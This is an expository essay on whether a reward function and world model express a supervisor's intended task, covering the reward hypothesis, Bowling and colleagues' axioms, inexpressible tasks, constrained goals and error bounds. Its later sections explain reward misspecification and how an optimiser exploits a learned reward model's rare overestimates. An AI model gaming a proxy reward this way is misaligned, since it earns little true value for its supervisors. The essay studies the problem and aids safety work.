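# When a Reward Function and a World Model Can Be Trusted to Describe the Intended Task

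## What a Markov decision process says about a task

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of a decision problem that runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state, a decision-maker (the agent) takes an action, and the world moves, partly by chance, to a new state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and a solution is a way of acting that maximises the expected sum of these numbers. Richard Bellman introduced the model in 1957. Operations researchers did most of the early work on it before artificial intelligence researchers adopted it for planning. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) surveys that use at length. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, also usually assumes an MDP.

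Giving a machine a Markov decision process (MDP) also tells it what to do, because the machine works out its behaviour from the reward function and world model it receives. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that the formalism defines optimal behaviour for a given reward but contains nothing about where the reward came from. So the mathematics alone cannot settle whether the behaviour matches the intentions of the supervisor, meaning the person or group whose wishes the task should express.

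### The parts of the model

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) writes an MDP as a list of six items, $(S, A, P, s_0, r, \gamma)$. A robot that must fetch coffee without making a mess can illustrate these items. The example is simplified from the office robot in the survey by Boutilier and colleagues. The robot stands at the coffee machine with a full cup. One corridor leads to the desk in 2 steps but crosses a door sill, where some coffee may spill. The other takes 5 steps and is smooth.

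The state space $S$ is the set of situations that the model distinguishes, such as by where the robot is, whether coffee has spilled, and whether the cup has arrived. Under the Markov assumption, a state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. This is an assumption about the description rather than the world. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a rule that mail must not sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. A state that records only whether mail is waiting is not enough to express that rule. Adding the waiting time to the state solves this but greatly increases the number of states.

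The action space $A$ is the set of moves available to the robot, here a step along one corridor or the other. The starting state $s_0$ has the robot at the machine. The transition model $P$ gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. It covers both the effects of the robot's moves and events outside its control, such as the arrival of mail. In the coffee task, the only uncertain entry in $P$ is the probability $p$ that the short route ends in a spill.

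The reward function $r$ gives a number to each state or, in many versions, to each transition. In the coffee task, delivery has a reward of 10, each step $-1$, and a spill $-c$. A spill dirties the floor but doesn't prevent delivery. The last component is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a mail run earns 10 at its start and 10 at its end and loses 4 over the four actions in between, for a total of 16. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same run is worth 12.2. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a problem never ends. The coffee task ends at delivery, so it doesn't need discounting, and $\gamma$ is 1 from here on.

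*Specification* (Van Roy, 2025) defines an MDP by its states, actions and transition probabilities, without a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an MDP without its reward a "world model". Separating the reward from the world model is useful because each can be wrong independently of the other.

### From a policy to a value

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, but if the agent sees the full state and rewards add up, the current state and the time are enough to choose the best action. The robot can choose between two policies, the short route and the long one.

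Following a policy produces a history, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurs. The return of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards. A clean trip by the short route returns $10 - 2 = 8$, a trip with a spill returns $8 - c$, and the long route always returns $10 - 5 = 5$. The value of a policy is its expected return, which means the return of each possible history weighted by how likely the policy makes it:

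$$V^{\pi} = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi)\, u(h)$$

For the short route this comes to $(1-p)\cdot 8 + p\,(8-c) = 8 - pc$, and for the long route it is 5. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, so several policies can be optimal. The short route is therefore better exactly when $pc < 3$.

The utility function $u$ in the formula scores whole histories, and the supervisor prefers one prospect to another when its expected score is higher. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences of this kind and states them without reference to the environment. The other factor, $\Pr(h \mid \pi)$, depends on the transition model and the policy, not on anyone's preferences.

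The reward function is the utility paid out in instalments. Bowling and colleagues define the reward of a step as the change in utility when that step joins the history so far. In the coffee task the instalments are −1 for each step, $-c$ at the sill if the coffee spills, and +10 at the desk, and they add up to the score of the whole trip. In general an instalment could depend on everything that came before it. For it to depend on the latest step $t$ alone, the utility has to satisfy

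$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

so that a history's score is the reward of its first step plus the discounted score of the rest. (Here the discount may vary from step to step.) Whether a supervisor's preferences have this form depends on some axioms about them. A supervisor who forgives the first spill of the week but not the second breaks the pattern, unless the state keeps count of spills.

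### When an MDP describes the task

To judge whether a reward expresses a task, we need a definition of the task that doesn't mention reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates what a supervisor, Alice, wants from the signal that will get a learning agent, Bob, to do it. The simplest of the paper's definitions of a task is enough here. It defines a task as a set of acceptable policies.

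An MDP *describes the task*, then, if every policy that is optimal in the model is acceptable to the supervisor in the real world. With $\hat P$ and $\hat r$ for the transition model and reward that the agent receives, and $\Pi_G$ for the acceptable policies, the condition is

$$\mathrm{OPT}(\hat P, \hat r) \subseteq \Pi_G .$$

The condition must hold for every optimal policy, because a weaker one can pass a reward that doesn't describe the task. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses a closely related condition: a robot that optimises its own reward is aligned with a human if all policies optimal under the robot's reward are also optimal under the human's. The paper shows the problem with weaker conditions using a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that reward, including the right one, so a test that required only one good optimal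 policy would pass a reward with no content. The coffee task has a milder case. With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 30$, the product is exactly 3, so the two routes tie and the robot may take either. If the supervisor accepts only the long route, this MDP fails the condition. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) applies the same standard and counts a reward as misspecified if even one of its optimal policies violates the supervisor's expectations.

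The condition is looser than related ones in other respects. Brown and colleagues require optimality under the human's reward, whereas a supervisor may well accept less. Abel and colleagues, in their main version, also require all acceptable policies to be optimal and all others to be strictly worse. That is a lot to require if the aim is only to do the task properly, because one acceptable policy is enough. However, Brown and colleagues compare two rewards in one shared environment. Here the agent's transition model may also be wrong, and its policy is judged by what it does in the real environment.

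An MDP describes the task, not the agent's skill. A robot with a perfect MDP can still spill the coffee if its planning algorithm is poor.

### A wrong world, a wrong reward, and both

The true reward is the one that would express what the supervisor wants, and the proxy reward is the one the agent optimises. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat the proxy as an approximation that agents use because real preferences are too complex to write down exactly. Work on language models uses the same terms, with the policy picking a response to a prompt. According to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), practitioners in this setting optimise a proxy because they typically cannot access the true reward.

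Regret is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy the agent follows. The situation of most interest here, where the agent's policy is optimal but under the wrong reward, is a special case in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

Suppose the coffee spills on one short trip in ten and the supervisor minds a spill as much as 50 steps of walking, so the true values are $p = 0.1$ and $c = 50$. The short route is then worth 3 and the long route 5, so the robot should take the long route. The table shows what happens when the robot's model has different values.

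| Robot's model | $p$ | $c$ | Short route, as modelled | Long route, as modelled | Route taken | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 | 50 | 3 | 5 | long | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong transition model | 0.02 | 50 | 7 | 5 | short | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong reward | 0.1 | 20 | 6 | 5 | short | 3 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 0.02 | 250 | 3 | 5 | long | 5 | 0 |

In the second row, the robot has exactly the supervisor's reward function but still takes the wrong route, because its model predicts a spill on only one trip in fifty. In the third row, its model has the correct spill probability, but its reward function sets the penalty for a spill too low. The robot takes the same route and causes the same spills in both cases. Its choice depends only on the product $pc$, so an observer must know the robot's $p$ to infer $c$ from its behaviour.

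In the last row, the robot underestimates the chance of a spill by a factor of five and overestimates the penalty by the same factor. The errors cancel, so it values the short route correctly and behaves perfectly. By the criterion above, this MDP describes the task, but only in this office as it stands. If a lid on the cup reduced the true chance of a spill to 0.04, the short route would be worth 6 and would be the right choice. A robot that still underestimated the chance fivefold, at 0.008, and still set the penalty at 250 would also choose it. Correcting only the probability to 0.04 would make the robot's behaviour worse, because the short route would then look worth −2 and the robot would take the long route unnecessarily.

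Abel and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't involve cancelling errors. For some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in all of them. If Alice doesn't know which environment Bob will be in, she may be unable to write a reward that is right everywhere it might be used.

The short route has a regret of 2, but its true value is still 3, which is better than having no robot and no coffee. Marklund and colleagues object to regret because it measures the distance from the best outcome, and so does not distinguish a merely second-rate result from a harmful one. Some researchers divide regret by the gap between the best and the worst policy, but in an office with two routes this makes the problem worse, since the short route then scores 1, the maximum, while still being useful. The supervisor decides what counts as acceptable. Brown and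 colleagues have an approximate version of their condition, which lets a policy fall short of the best by up to a margin $\epsilon$ in any state. If the supervisor accepts a margin of 2, nothing in the table is a failure.

### From a wish to a policy

The figure of 50 starts as a supervisor's wish, which the supervisor puts into words or examples. A programmer or a learning algorithm turns those into a reward, and the agent derives a policy from the reward and its transition model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word "specification" for conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want from it. Analytics India Magazine reports that DeepMind researchers distinguished the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour).

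Some tasks can be translated into a reward simply and safely. For chess, *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for all others. A coding agent that maintains a company's software is at the other extreme. Marklund and colleagues list what its reward might consist of, and each option is only a proxy for what people want: a count of unit tests passed, a model fitted to human ratings, a written constitution, or some mixture.

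If the proxy depends on the true reward only through a message of $k$ bits, it cannot contain more than $k$ bits of information about the true reward. "Fetch coffee without making a mess" is a short message that fits $c = 20$ and $c = 50$ equally well. General knowledge of offices may lead to a good guess, but it is not enough to distinguish this supervisor from a more relaxed one.

Doubt about $p$ is largely doubt about a fact, since somebody could count spills. Doubt about $c$ is of a different kind. The supervisor doesn't yet know which formal statement of the wish is right, but could in principle work it out. Marklund and colleagues call this specification uncertainty, and they apply the idea to the transition model too, since a person may know perfectly well how an office works and still be unsure which program would reproduce it.

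Researchers disagree about how much of this chain to trust, and most of their positions fall under four views. The first is that a reward can specify a task exactly, and Bowling and colleagues give the axioms that a supervisor's preferences must satisfy for this to be true. The second is that an approximate reward is good enough if it is close to the true one under a measure that limits regret, such as the one Skalse, Motwani and Gleave (2023) construct in *STARC*. The third, held by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is that a written reward is only evidence about the task, and the agent should interpret it in light of the situations its designer had in mind. The fourth, held by Mechergui and Sreedharan, is that the task is the behaviour the supervisor expects, and that there may be no single true reward.

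## The view that a task can be stated exactly as a reward

The best-known form of this view is Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. Introductory texts such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still present MDPs on this basis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the hypothesis among the field's dogmas. Sutton's wording is too loose to prove or refute because it doesn't define a goal. Bowling and colleagues therefore define a goal as a set of preferences and prove exactly which preferences a reward can express.

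### The five axioms

Preferences here rank prospects, which are probability distributions over histories. Bowling and colleagues extend these preferences to policies by assuming that a supervisor prefers one policy to another if, from some length of history onwards, the supervisor always prefers the histories the first policy produces. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) calls this a natural choice but only one of several. Four of the five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory of the 1940s. The coffee robot can illustrate all five.

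Completeness means that the supervisor can compare any two prospects. They may be indifferent between a late cup and a lukewarm one, but they may not call a stained carpet and a missed meeting incomparable. Transitivity rules out cycles. If the supervisor prefers the short route to the long one and the long one to having no coffee, they must prefer the short route to having no coffee.

Independence requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when both are given the same chance of a third outcome. Suppose the supervisor prefers a slow, clean trip to a quick trip with a spill. Then the coffee machine starts breaking down on half of all mornings, when no coffee comes whatever the robot does. The breakdowns affect both prospects equally, so the supervisor must still prefer the slow, clean trip.

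With a spill penalty of 50, a clean short trip is worth 8, a long trip 5, and a short trip with a spill −42. If a supervisor ranks the trips in that order, continuity requires some spill probability at which the supervisor considers the short route exactly as good as the long one, which is 6 percent with these values.

Given these four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function over histories. The rewards that add up to this utility may still depend on the whole past, but the reward hypothesis requires a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to guarantee that the reward is Markov.

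It is easiest to see without discounting. A coin toss decides between a good trip and a bad one, and the robot must take one extra step before one of the two. The supervisor must not mind which trip the step delays. If the trips are worth 8 and 5 and a step costs 1, the expected utility is 6 either way. In general each transition $t$ has its own discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and for any prospects $A$ and $B$ the supervisor must be indifferent between two mixtures:

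$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A .$$

Here $t\cdot A$ is the prospect in which $t$ happens and then $A$ follows. The axiom means that putting $t$ in front of any two prospects multiplies the difference between their utilities by $\gamma(t)$.

We can now define the reward $r(t)$ as the utility of the transition $t$ by itself, with the utility of the empty history set to zero. Substituting a history $h$ for $A$ and the empty history for $B$ in the axiom gives the recursion from the previous section, $u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$.

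The Markov Reward Theorem says, at its core, that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward and some transition-dependent discount produce, through this recursion, a utility function whose expected values reproduce the preferences. Because the discount can vary, the theorem covers tasks that end (the discount drops to 0 at the end), endless tasks with a constant discount, and tasks that depend on average reward. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so any dispute is about the axioms and assumptions rather than the derivation.

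The reward is unique up to a positive factor. Doubling every reward leaves the task unchanged, but adding a constant to the reward of each step can change it. If coffee never spilled, the short route would be worth 8 and the long one 5. Adding 2 to the reward of each step would make them worth 12 and 15, so the robot would take the long one.

The fifth axiom is the least familiar, but it is closely related to a simpler one in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), which had already extended the older utility theory to sequences of decisions. Under the simpler axiom, if the supervisor prefers $A$ to $B$, they must also prefer $t\cdot A$ to $t\cdot B$, so what has already happened does not change the ranking of what may come next. Bowling and colleagues prove that the two axioms are equivalent once discounts above 1 are allowed.

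Bowling and colleagues also treat the more usual case, where the preferences belong to a designer rather than to the agent. The designer may observe things that the agent cannot. The supervisor in the office, for example, can see a puddle on the floor that the robot has no sensor for. If the designer's preferences over their own histories satisfy the five axioms, they can be expressed as a reward that depends on what the designer observes. The designer sends this reward to the agent with the discount already applied, so the robot may receive a penalty for a puddle it cannot detect. The theorem guarantees that the penalty correctly reflects the supervisor's preferences, but not that the robot can work out how to avoid it.

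### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel and colleagues had reached a less favourable result in 2021 by starting from behaviour in a known environment. They allow a task to be a set of acceptable policies, a partial order on policies (some excellent, some good and some to avoid), or a partial order on trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length. For example, an order on trajectories can rank reaching a goal safely within thirty steps above reaching a subgoal within twenty. These richer definitions are useful because, in a grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

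Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three definitions, some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward. Abel and Ho informally restate the result as a claim about every finite environment. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

One task that a reward cannot express is to always move in the same direction across a grid, when the state records only the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. But if all four are optimal from every square, then every direction is optimal in every square, so any zigzag is optimal too.

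A smaller example resembles the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In Abel and colleagues' version, an agent with two states and two actions must choose each action in exactly one state. In the office, the robot might make one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon, and the supervisor might want it to use each corridor once a day so that the carpets wear evenly. The short and long corridors earn rewards $m_S$ and $m_L$ in the morning, and $a_S$ and $a_L$ in the afternoon. The two good days are worth $m_S + a_L$ and $m_L + a_S$, and the two bad days are worth $m_S + a_S$ and $m_L + a_L$. Both pairs have the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both good days worth more than both bad ones.

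The reason is general. Starting from any policy, an agent can reach an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time without ever losing value. If every acceptable policy is better than all the rest, a path that starts in the acceptable set never leaves it. The two good days differ in both choices, and every path between them goes through a bad day. Abel and colleagues also prove that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help.

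They give a procedure for deciding whether suitable rewards exist in any particular case. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, can search for rewards that satisfy them all. For a set of acceptable policies, the program requires that they all have equal value and that each neighbouring policy outside the set is worse by at least $\epsilon$, and it makes $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, the procedure returns the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that none exist.

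Neighbours are policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Checking them is enough, because a path of improvements from any bad policy to an optimal one must pass through a neighbour. With four states and three actions, for example, there are 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours. The procedure runs in polynomial time as long as rewards can take any value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, finding rewards that match a given order of policies becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

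To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and ran the program on each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another, which fits the argument about paths. It was higher when acceptable policies only had to beat the rest than when they also had to tie for best. Inexpressible tasks therefore occur outside contrived examples, but a random set of policies isn't much like anything a person would ask for, so the experiment gives little idea of how often a real wish has this problem.

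The standard in these results is also higher than the one in the previous section, which didn't require every acceptable policy to be optimal. A supervisor who only wants even wear on the carpets can give a reward of 1 for the short corridor in the morning and 1 for the long corridor in the afternoon, so that the only optimal policy is an acceptable one. This works for any task with at least one acceptable policy that picks a definite action in each state, because the supervisor can reward only that action.

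This is a strong point in favour of exactness, but the trick has drawbacks. Under this reward, the other good day (long corridor first) scores 0, while both bad days score 1. A half-trained robot that happened to start with the good habit would learn to abandon it. The supervisor also has to know the right policy before writing the reward.

### Adding memory to the state

Bowling and colleagues answer the counterexamples in two ways. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, not described above, an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so under their assumptions neither can be preferred to the other. This is convincing if the state really is unreachable. However, a supervisor may reasonably want the robot to stop for a fire alarm even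 though its transition model gives alarms a probability of zero, because the model could be wrong.

The XOR task violates the fifth axiom. After a morning in the short corridor the supervisor wants the long one, and after a morning in the long corridor the short one, so the ranking of what comes next depends on the past. Adding the relevant past to the state fixes this. If the afternoon state records which corridor the robot used that morning, a reward of 1 for taking the other corridor gives 1 to both good days and 0 to both bad ones. Bowling and colleagues credit later work by Abel's group with showing that a simple construction of this kind resolves the example. It also works for moving in a constant direction, where the state must include the agent's last direction as well as its position. This requires at most five versions of each square, one for each direction and one for the start.

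A supervisor who satisfies the other four axioms can always get a Markov reward by making the whole history part of the state. The fifth axiom therefore mainly tests whether the state records enough, rather than limiting what people may want. But recording the whole history can require very many states, since twenty trips with two routes each have over a million possible histories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest that designers use their algorithms to check the state. If the algorithms find no reward for a task, the state may be leaving out something the task needs.

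### Constraints, catastrophes and risk

Memory doesn't help when a supervisor's preferences break independence or continuity. The standard example is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises the expected total of one reward function while keeping the expected totals of others above set limits. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, thinks most problems are easiest to state with several objectives. One of his examples is software for a car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

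Suppose the supervisor wants coffee quickly but will accept a spill on at most 5 percent of trips. The short route spills on 10 percent of trips, and the long route never spills. The reward, which ignores spills, is 8 for the short route and 5 for the long one. The best policy within the spill limit chooses between the routes at random with equal probability, which gives an average reward of 6.5 and spills on exactly 5 percent of trips.

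If the limit is replaced with a penalty $c$ for each spill, no value of $c$ makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one. If $c$ is below 30, the robot always takes the short route and spills twice as often as allowed. If $c$ is above 30, it always takes the long route. At exactly 30, the two routes tie and every mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the short route.

Szepesvári makes the general point with a similar two-state example. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained MDP may not. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting when the problem has such constraints. He also finds that methods for single rewards remain useful, because they can solve the constrained problem if a second process keeps adjusting the penalty as the policy changes.

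A supervisor who would accept the long route every time can still use a single reward, with any penalty above 30. The problem arises only if the supervisor insists on the extra 1.5.

Bowling and colleagues respond that goals of this kind violate their axioms. On its own, the long route is better than the short one, because the short one exceeds the limit. If each is mixed with an equal chance of the long route, the order reverses, because the mixture that includes the short route is within the limit and faster. This reversal violates independence. These goals also violate continuity. The half-and-half mixture is best, the long route is next and the short route is worst, but adding any further chance of the short route to the best mixture breaks the limit, so no mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the long route.

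Their appendix contains a more intuitive objection. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose a route and gets the short one. It now faces a 10 percent chance of a spill, which the limit forbids, so it should abandon its plan. The plan was acceptable only because of what the robot would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses the same violations to argue the opposite. It argues that living things pursue goals in the form of minimum requirements, and that no single reward can represent such goals. Which side is right depends on what the limit is for. For one robot on one trip, the coin objection is hard to answer. But a manager of a hundred robots may reasonably care about the overall rate of spills, and then what one robot may do depends on what the others do. If the manager's limit is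 on the actual number of spills rather than their probability, adding a running count to the state solves the problem.

Absolute prohibitions are another hard case. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider a supervisor for whom one outcome is infinitely bad, so that any chance of it is worse than any prospect without it. These preferences violate continuity but not independence. If a spill were such an outcome, no finite penalty $c$ would work in every office, because the robot would take the short route whenever the spill probability was below $3/c$. With a penalty of 300, for example, it would accept any risk below 1 percent.

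If no amount of ordinary reward can make up for an unsafe outcome, the reward must be a pair of numbers, as Shakerinava and colleagues show using a theorem that Hausner proved in 1954. The agent compares policies on safety first and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. Optimal policies in this setting keep many convenient properties of ordinary MDPs that constrained MDPs lose. But a robot with this reward would take a detour of a thousand steps to reduce the chance of a spill by one in a billion. Where every action carries a slightly different risk, the ordinary reward would never matter. Many people who say that nothing could make up for an outcome probably don't mean it, and a large finite penalty would describe their wishes better.

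Goals about risk fall in between. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses an action that pays 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor scores a policy by its average total minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2 and scores $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$. Choosing the opposite of the first payment always gives a total of 1 and scores 1. This cautious policy is better when $\lambda$ is above 2, but it has to remember the first payment. Bowling and colleagues treat this as a violation of the fifth axiom that extra memory can repair. If the state includes the first payment, a reward for choosing the opposite action leads to the right behaviour.

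The repair reproduces the policy but not the preference behind it. With $\lambda = 3$, a certain total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. Mixing each with an equal chance of a certain 2 changes the scores to 0.75 and about 1.19, which reverses their order. A variance penalty therefore violates independence, and adding memory to the state does not fix this. A supervisor who simply dislikes risk can avoid the problem by valuing each extra unit of the total less than the one before. These values define an ordinary utility function over histories, which a Markov reward can express if the state includes the running total.

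### Exact rewards in practice

A reward is most likely to be exact when the supervisor's wish is a written rule. The rules of chess define a win, and for a supervisor who wants only to win, nothing outside the game counts. Even here, the state must include how often each position has occurred, because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times.

A proof checker such as Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so a reward of 1 for acceptance expresses the task of proving a given formal statement. The reward doesn't express the task a mathematician had in mind if the formal statement translates the theorem poorly, or if they wanted a proof that people could learn from.

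Small differences between rewards matter even in simple cases. For a maze, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* suggests a reward of −1 per step, which makes the shortest path optimal. It also mentions a reward of +100 for reaching the goal and −10 for hitting an obstacle. Without discounting, this second reward makes every route that reaches the goal and avoids the obstacles equally good, however long it takes.

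An exact reward can also be hard to learn from. In chess and in proofs, the agent receives it only at the end and may need a very long time to find it by trial and error. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the usual remedy, replacing the original reward with a more informative one, and warns that a poor replacement can lead to unintended behaviour. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who earns a reward for beating yesterday's time but loses nothing for getting slower, so the best plan under that reward is to alternate between improving and getting slower forever.

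The theorems establish that a suitable reward exists, but someone still has to find it. Both groups provide efficient procedures for constructing one, but these need information that supervisors rarely have. The linear program of Abel and colleagues needs the full transition model and a list of acceptable policies, and the reward it produces may not carry over to another environment. Anyone with such a list could simply give the agent one of the policies, without using a reward. Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining goals by behaviour because it leaves an intelligent agent with little to work out.

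Their own procedure starts from preferences instead. It ranks every possible transition, alone and repeated twice, then searches for break-even probabilities that turn the ranking into numbers. The ranking takes roughly $n \log n$ comparisons, where $n$ is twice the number of transitions. For an agent with 1,000 possible observations and 10 actions, the ranking alone takes nearly 300,000 comparisons, and the supervisor's answers must all be consistent with the axioms. If the agent reads text or looks at images, nobody could even list the transitions.

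## The view that an approximately correct reward is good enough

A supervisor who cannot answer hundreds of thousands of comparisons consistently may still be able to write a nearly correct reward, which on this view is good enough. To trust that reward, the supervisor needs an error bound, which is a proof that the agent's regret stays below one limit if the reward's error is below another. The STARC measures of Skalse and colleagues give such bounds. A cruder measure, the largest error anywhere in the reward, also gives one, and the proof takes only a few lines.

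### A bound on the error everywhere

Suppose the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, and the agent's transition model is correct. The task never ends, so the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The first step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ to the value of a policy, the second adds at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, and so on. The value of any policy under the proxy is therefore within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of its true value.

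Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy, $\hat\pi$ the best policy under the proxy, $V$ the true value and $\hat V$ the value according to the proxy. Then

$$V^{\pi^*} \le \hat V^{\pi^*} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le \hat V^{\hat\pi} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le V^{\hat\pi} + \tfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is optimal under the proxy. The regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. We can't tighten this bound if we know only $\varepsilon$. Suppose the true reward for one of two actions is higher by $2\varepsilon$ at every step. A proxy that underrates that action by $\varepsilon$ and overrates the other by $\varepsilon$ makes them tie, and an agent that always chooses the worse action loses $2\varepsilon$ per step.

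When true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a policy's value lies between 0 and 100. If the approximate reward is never off by more than 0.01, the regret is at most 2. If the error can reach 0.5, the bound rises to 100, which every policy satisfies.

The bound can even guarantee the strict condition from the first section, that every optimal policy in the model is acceptable. If every unacceptable policy has regret above $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the agent cannot choose one, so a supervisor who tolerates regret up to that level can rely completely on a reward they know to be wrong.

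The largest error can also be much larger than the regret it causes. Doubling every reward creates large errors but no regret, which is why STARC measures ignore differences in scale. In the coffee task, a spill penalty of 20 instead of 50 is an error of 30, but the short route leads to a spill only one time in ten. The proxy therefore overrates that route by 3 and values the long route correctly, so the regret cannot exceed 3 and is actually 2. The errors that matter are those along the best policy and along the policy the agent chooses, and nobody knows before training which policy the agent will choose.

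### Average error

Developers cannot check a learned reward model in every state, so they measure its average error on a set of data. Suppose a reward model is right on 99.9 percent of its data and wrong by 10 on the states that make up the other 0.1 percent. Its average error is 0.01. If 0.01 were its largest error, the regret could be at most 2, as above.

But suppose the rare states have a true reward of 0, the model assigns them 10, and the agent can reach them quickly and stay there. Elsewhere it could earn a true reward of 1 per step. Under the model, staying in the rare states is worth about 1,000 and everything else at most 100. The agent therefore goes to the rare states and earns no true reward there, so its regret is nearly 100, the largest possible.

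The direction of the error matters. If the model had given those states −10, the agent would have avoided them, which would have hurt its performance only if the best policy needed to visit them. Optimisation tends to find overestimates because they make a policy look better than the alternatives.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term error-regret mismatch for when a reward model has low error on the data but leads to large regret. They ask which data distributions prevent this. A data distribution $D$ gives the probability of each state-action pair in the training data. It is safe, for an error $\varepsilon$ and a regret $L$, if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ under $D$ leads to a regret below $L$. Errors are divided by the range of the true reward, and regret by the difference in return between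 the best and worst policies.

Half of their answer supports the view. If the data give every state-action pair some probability, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. The reason is that an average error of $\varepsilon$ can at worst fall entirely on one pair, where it can be no larger than $\varepsilon / D(s,a)$. This limits the largest error, and the simple guarantee then applies. With a slightly better constant than this argument gives, Fluri and colleagues prove that $D$ is safe whenever

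$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}\,J}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L ,$$

where $\mathrm{range}\,J$ is the gap between the best and worst policy values and $\mathrm{range}\,R$ the gap between the highest and lowest rewards.

The minimum in the formula makes the bound very demanding. If a task has a million state-action pairs and the data cover them equally, which is the most favourable case, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 of the reward range to keep the normalised regret below 0.1. A better proof could loosen the bound by at most a factor of $\sqrt 2$. A language model's "actions" are whole responses, so it has far more than a million pairs.

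For a fixed error bound $\varepsilon$, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and visits only state-action pairs that make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model could be correct everywhere except on those pairs, and give each of them slightly more than the highest true reward. Its average error would stay below $\varepsilon$ because the pairs are rare. The bad policy would be optimal under this model because it would collect the highest reward at every step.

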